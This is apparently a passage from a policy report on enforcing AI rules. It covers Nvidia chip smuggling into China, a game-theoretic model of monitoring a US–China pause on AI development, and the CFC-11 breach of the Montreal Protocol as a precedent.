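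Buyers of smuggled chips face other problems besides the price. Nvidia doesn't service or support the machines, delivery can take several weeks or longer, and fraud is common. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One night the broker went to a hotel where an owner of B300 servers was said to be staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, and all those the broker asked were also middlemen.

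### How much smuggling comes to light

By the end of 2025, court cases and press investigations had alleged the diversion of chips with almost as much computing power as 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate how much more went unnoticed. The answer depends heavily on what share of all smuggled chips these cases and investigations uncovered. Suppose half of the alleged chips reached China. If that half was 25% of all the smuggled chips, the total was equivalent to 600,000 H100s. If it was 10%, the total was 1.5 million, and if it was 80%, the total was less than 200,000.

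Epoch AI used 25% as its middle value. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so it borrowed the figure from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

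Customs records support the idea that smuggling was large-scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Fisman and Wei used the same kind of gap to study customs fraud. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, searched trade records from 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap for Malaysia alone. Sellers within China hardly hide, and the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three online marketplaces, but American investigators have no power to act there.

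If a smuggler has a 25% chance of being punished, the break-even sanction is four times the smuggler's gain. In July 2025, when a server brought in about $150,000 more than it cost, a sanction of $600,000 per server would have been enough. At December 2026 prices, the gain is $1.8–2.5 million before expenses, so the sanction would have to be $7–10 million per server. The required sanction is probably higher, because Epoch AI's 25% figure includes smuggling that journalists exposed but no court has punished. Few smugglers could pay such fines, which leaves prison as the main deterrent.

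In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of those servers reached China in April and May 2025. In a smaller case, a plea deal covered 1,776 H100s. A smuggler caught after many deliveries may also expose the earlier ones, so the risk grows with every sale.

Chip makers could see more than anyone else of where their chips go, but they mostly see only the first sale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell servers to data centres and cloud companies. Huang said the smuggling happened several sales further down the chain, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip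 smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has obeyed the export rules and, as The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports, has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but asked Nvidia for its sales records only in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and is still investigating.

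KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel that week, said the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker. A chip maker that looks too closely at a customer may lose billions of dollars in sales, whereas an employer loses nothing by reporting wages to the tax authority. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect diverted chips. Two bipartisan bills before Congress would add further controls.

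### The four cases compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about enforcement as it stood in late 2026.

| Evader | Gain | What outsiders can see | Evader's handicap | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A lead over rivals, or savings on tests | Large data centres, but not skipped tests or small experiments | High for a secret training run, very low for a skipped test | High for limits on large training runs, doubtful for testing and reporting |
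| Business that skips review | Wages and waiting time | Logs and payroll, if anyone audits them | Low, and falling as AI makes fewer mistakes | Signatures nearly always, careful reading much less often |
| User of open weights | Help that other models refuse | Downloads and published changes, but nothing on a private machine | A model some months behind, and the cost of running it | Low among people who want forbidden help |
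| Buyer of smuggled chips | Computing power that is not lawfully for sale, worth at least $1.8 million more per server than its US price to the keenest buyers | Large orders, customs gaps and advertisements, but rarely a chip's final location | 2.5–6 times the American price, no support, frequent fraud | Poor up to 2025, probably better since prices rose |

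## Secret development under an agreement between states

No court can collect a fine from the United States or China, so a state caught breaking an agreement on AI mainly loses the restraint that the other side promised in return. If two countries have paused their most advanced AI development and one is caught secretly continuing, the other can resume its own, which restarts the race they had agreed to avoid. This resumption is the main part of the sanction, F, because a country can do it without anyone else's help, though states can also impose trade restrictions or worse.

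The AI Futures Project proposed an agreement of this kind, called Plan A, in July 2026. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of the top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in the meantime. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to work out when two governments would keep to such a pause, and for how long.

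### Four outcomes for each country

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. A government can end up in one of four situations.

| Outcome for the country | Symbol | Chance of catastrophe | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | T | 20% | 3.2 |
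| Both pause | C | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both advance | R | 40% | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | S | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan builds these values from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, they share control equally, so each gets (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets all the control, but the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the deduction from 0.2 to 0.8, so it gets (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

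Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. It gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and receive 1.0 each, although each would have received 2.5 if both had paused.

### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

A secret advance succeeds if it stays hidden until the follower has caught up. The leader can respond during that period, which Gan calls the response window, w. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. Catching up takes this long because the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, but as the gap closes, there is less to pick up and it has to rely on its own slower research.

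Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets R, and one that isn't gets T, so it prefers to comply when

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w.

In the example, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, and dividing by 12 months gives 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring at this rate has only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, but that is enough to deter one. As with a firm, cheating raises the country's payoff by 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and getting caught lowers it by 2.2 (3.2 − 1.0), so the break-even chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

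A country that tries secret development anyway succeeds 68% of the time. This level of deterrence works only on a government that weighs the outcomes as the model assumes. A government that cared more about control, or was too confident of its own secrecy, would not be deterred and would probably succeed.

More monitoring would help, but a state has to agree to it, whereas a regulator can send inspectors to a firm. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is otherwise worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring would catch a secret advance within 12 months only 49% of the time. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would accept.

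### Why the window shrinks

A pause on AI development doesn't necessarily stop anyone from building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap between the follower and the leader's paused AI stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power and so needs less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
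|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They would switch at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause would be so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

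Cooperation would hold only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its research, or if computing power doubled every three months. By the same logic, an agreement that also froze computing power would keep the window at 12 months. The countries could also commit to equal safety research and let inspectors verify it, which would make cooperation safer, and so more valuable, and extend it to month 25.5.

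The model assumes that a follower cheating in secret works as fast as it would in the open. Scher's guess that a ban would cut research effort to a small fraction suggests it would be slower. But secrecy would have to slow the follower a great deal to matter here. Cutting the speed of its own research by 25% lengthens the initial window only from 12 months to 13.5, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's methods.

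Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The dates depend heavily on the values assigned to survival and control, which Gan says no evidence guides. If sole control were worth 6 instead of 4, the countries would need a window of 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

The model's definition of success is also open to question. The follower wins once it overtakes the leader's paused AI, but in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. So a secret advance is worth the risk only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

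### When the leader would rather not retaliate

A fine moves money from one party to another, but resuming development endangers everyone. In the example, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. The leader still resumes, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. A leader that feared the race more might prefer to let the follower win, and detection would not deter a follower that knew this.

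Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks of the scenario behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat believable, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day. But there is less to gain from avoiding the race, and at the standard monitoring cost the agreement ends almost immediately.

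### Rivals that are nearly equal

An agreement between near-equals is harder to sustain because the leader has less time to react. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

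If the two countries' AI is equally capable, a country that secretly advances its AI takes the lead immediately. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months' worth of progress is enough, cooperation is never possible at the standard monitoring cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth, cooperation holds until month 12.4.

Unequal prospects can shorten or lengthen an agreement, depending on which state they favour. If the leader would expect 55% of the control after an open race, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating, and cooperation would end at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If the leader would expect only 45%, the follower would be less tempted to cheat, and cooperation would last until month 25.7.

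### Whether restraint needs strong enforcement

The case for all this monitoring assumes that a successful secret advance is worth more than cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task.) They begin with the usual case for racing, in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. As in Gan's example, racing is better whatever the rival does.

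They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research and could provoke a preventive war. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A small lead in AI may bring little military advantage, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre. With these values, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. In Gan's formula, T would equal C, so the logarithm would be zero and the agreement would need no monitoring.

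That conclusion depends on two numbers being exactly equal, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat them only as a ranking. If racing alone were worth 3.1, a 5% chance of detection would deter it, compared with 33% at the original value of 4. So how much enforcement an agreement needs depends largely on whether AI can bring lasting dominance, a dispute nobody can settle yet.

Even with the tie, a country does better to race if its rival is racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other is holding back. In Gan's model too, both countries may race even though enough monitoring is available, simply because each expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

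Others think such agreements are less stable than Gan's model implies. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to verify a pause may also learn how to attack it. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this danger. If the danger were equally large, the total cost would double, and the states in the example would not reach an agreement.

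Better technology could reduce both costs. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a tamper-resistant processor that would certify what each chip has been used for. Rival states could design it together or each supply some of the parts. Aarne and Petrie mostly discuss detection and assume that retaliation would then deter violations.

States could also threaten a heavier penalty than resuming development. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that came close to superintelligence. A heavier penalty deters evasion even when detection is less likely, but it makes mistakes far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed the site housed a secret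 project. Missiles might also be the only threat left as projects became harder to hack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary.

### The return of a banned chemical

No agreement to pause AI has been tested, but states have dealt with a secret breach of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. From 2010, the treaty banned production of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and insulating foam. In 2018, after countries had reported almost no production for years, scientists announced that emissions were rising. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above their 2002–2012 average.

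Measurements at remote sites showed that somebody was producing CFC-11, but not where. Two stations closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan, recorded growing spikes of the gas when polluted air passed over them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced these spikes to eastern China. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts the region's increase in emissions at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global rise. Scientists could not locate the rest because, according to NASA, the monitoring network had gaps.

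Most of the evaders made foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that confirmed using CFC-11, and traders said most of the industry used it. They cited its quality and low price. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* reports that CFC-11 was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper. One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show" when inspectors came, and CFC-11 producers kept moving to avoid them.

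Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. If users saved $150 on each tonne, the whole industry saved $4–15 million a year. That excludes the value of the better foam and the producers' profits, but it is still very small compared with the damage to the ozone layer.

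The ban on CFC-11 had been easy to accept because foam makers had a cheap legal substitute, HCFC-141b. That substitute also damages ozone, and NRDC's *Rise of Ozone-Depleting HCFC-141b Emissions Raises Questions* explains that the treaty has limited its supply in developing countries since 2013. EIA suspected that the resulting shortage, together with lax enforcement, led as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized companies to switch to CFC-11, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, the limit on HCFC-141b raised the cost of obeying the ban on CFC-11.

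The breach ended quickly after the scientists published their findings. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, back to about their 2008–2012 level. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. Montzka and colleagues credit tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. But China's own inspections had found only small amounts of production. Perhaps many producers stopped when they heard that inspectors were coming.

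Other states hardly punished China. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. The treaty's members adopted decisions reminding one another of their reporting duties and the need to combat illegal activity, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Resuming their own CFC production in retaliation would have damaged the ozone layer further and gained them almost nothing.

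The Chinese government had little reason to protect the evaders, because the savings went to small factories that it could fine or close, while the violations embarrassed the whole country. An AI company that broke a treaty without its government's knowledge would be in a similar position to the foam makers, but a government that ran the secret project itself would not want it found.

The CFC-11 emissions were also easier to detect than a secret AI project would be, and detecting them still took more than five years. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where foreign scientists can measure it without anyone's permission, while a hidden training run leaves no comparable trace. If monitoring an AI pause took five years on average to uncover a secret project, the chance of finding it within Gan's initial 12-month window would be 18%, below the 32% needed.

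Late detection did limited harm to the ozone layer. The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023) reports that the illegal emissions probably delayed the layer's recovery by a year, and could have delayed it by as much as a decade had they continued. The delay may turn out somewhat longer, because much of the gas is still inside the foam and will slowly leak out. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production added 90,000–725,000 tonnes to this stock. A rival's secret AI project, in contrast, could do its damage within the first year.

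Even after this experience, the treaty's members have struggled to agree on better monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they discussed new measuring stations in poorly covered regions but could not settle issues such as arrangements for host countries, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. Measurements of another controlled gas, HFC-23, still don't match the emissions countries report.
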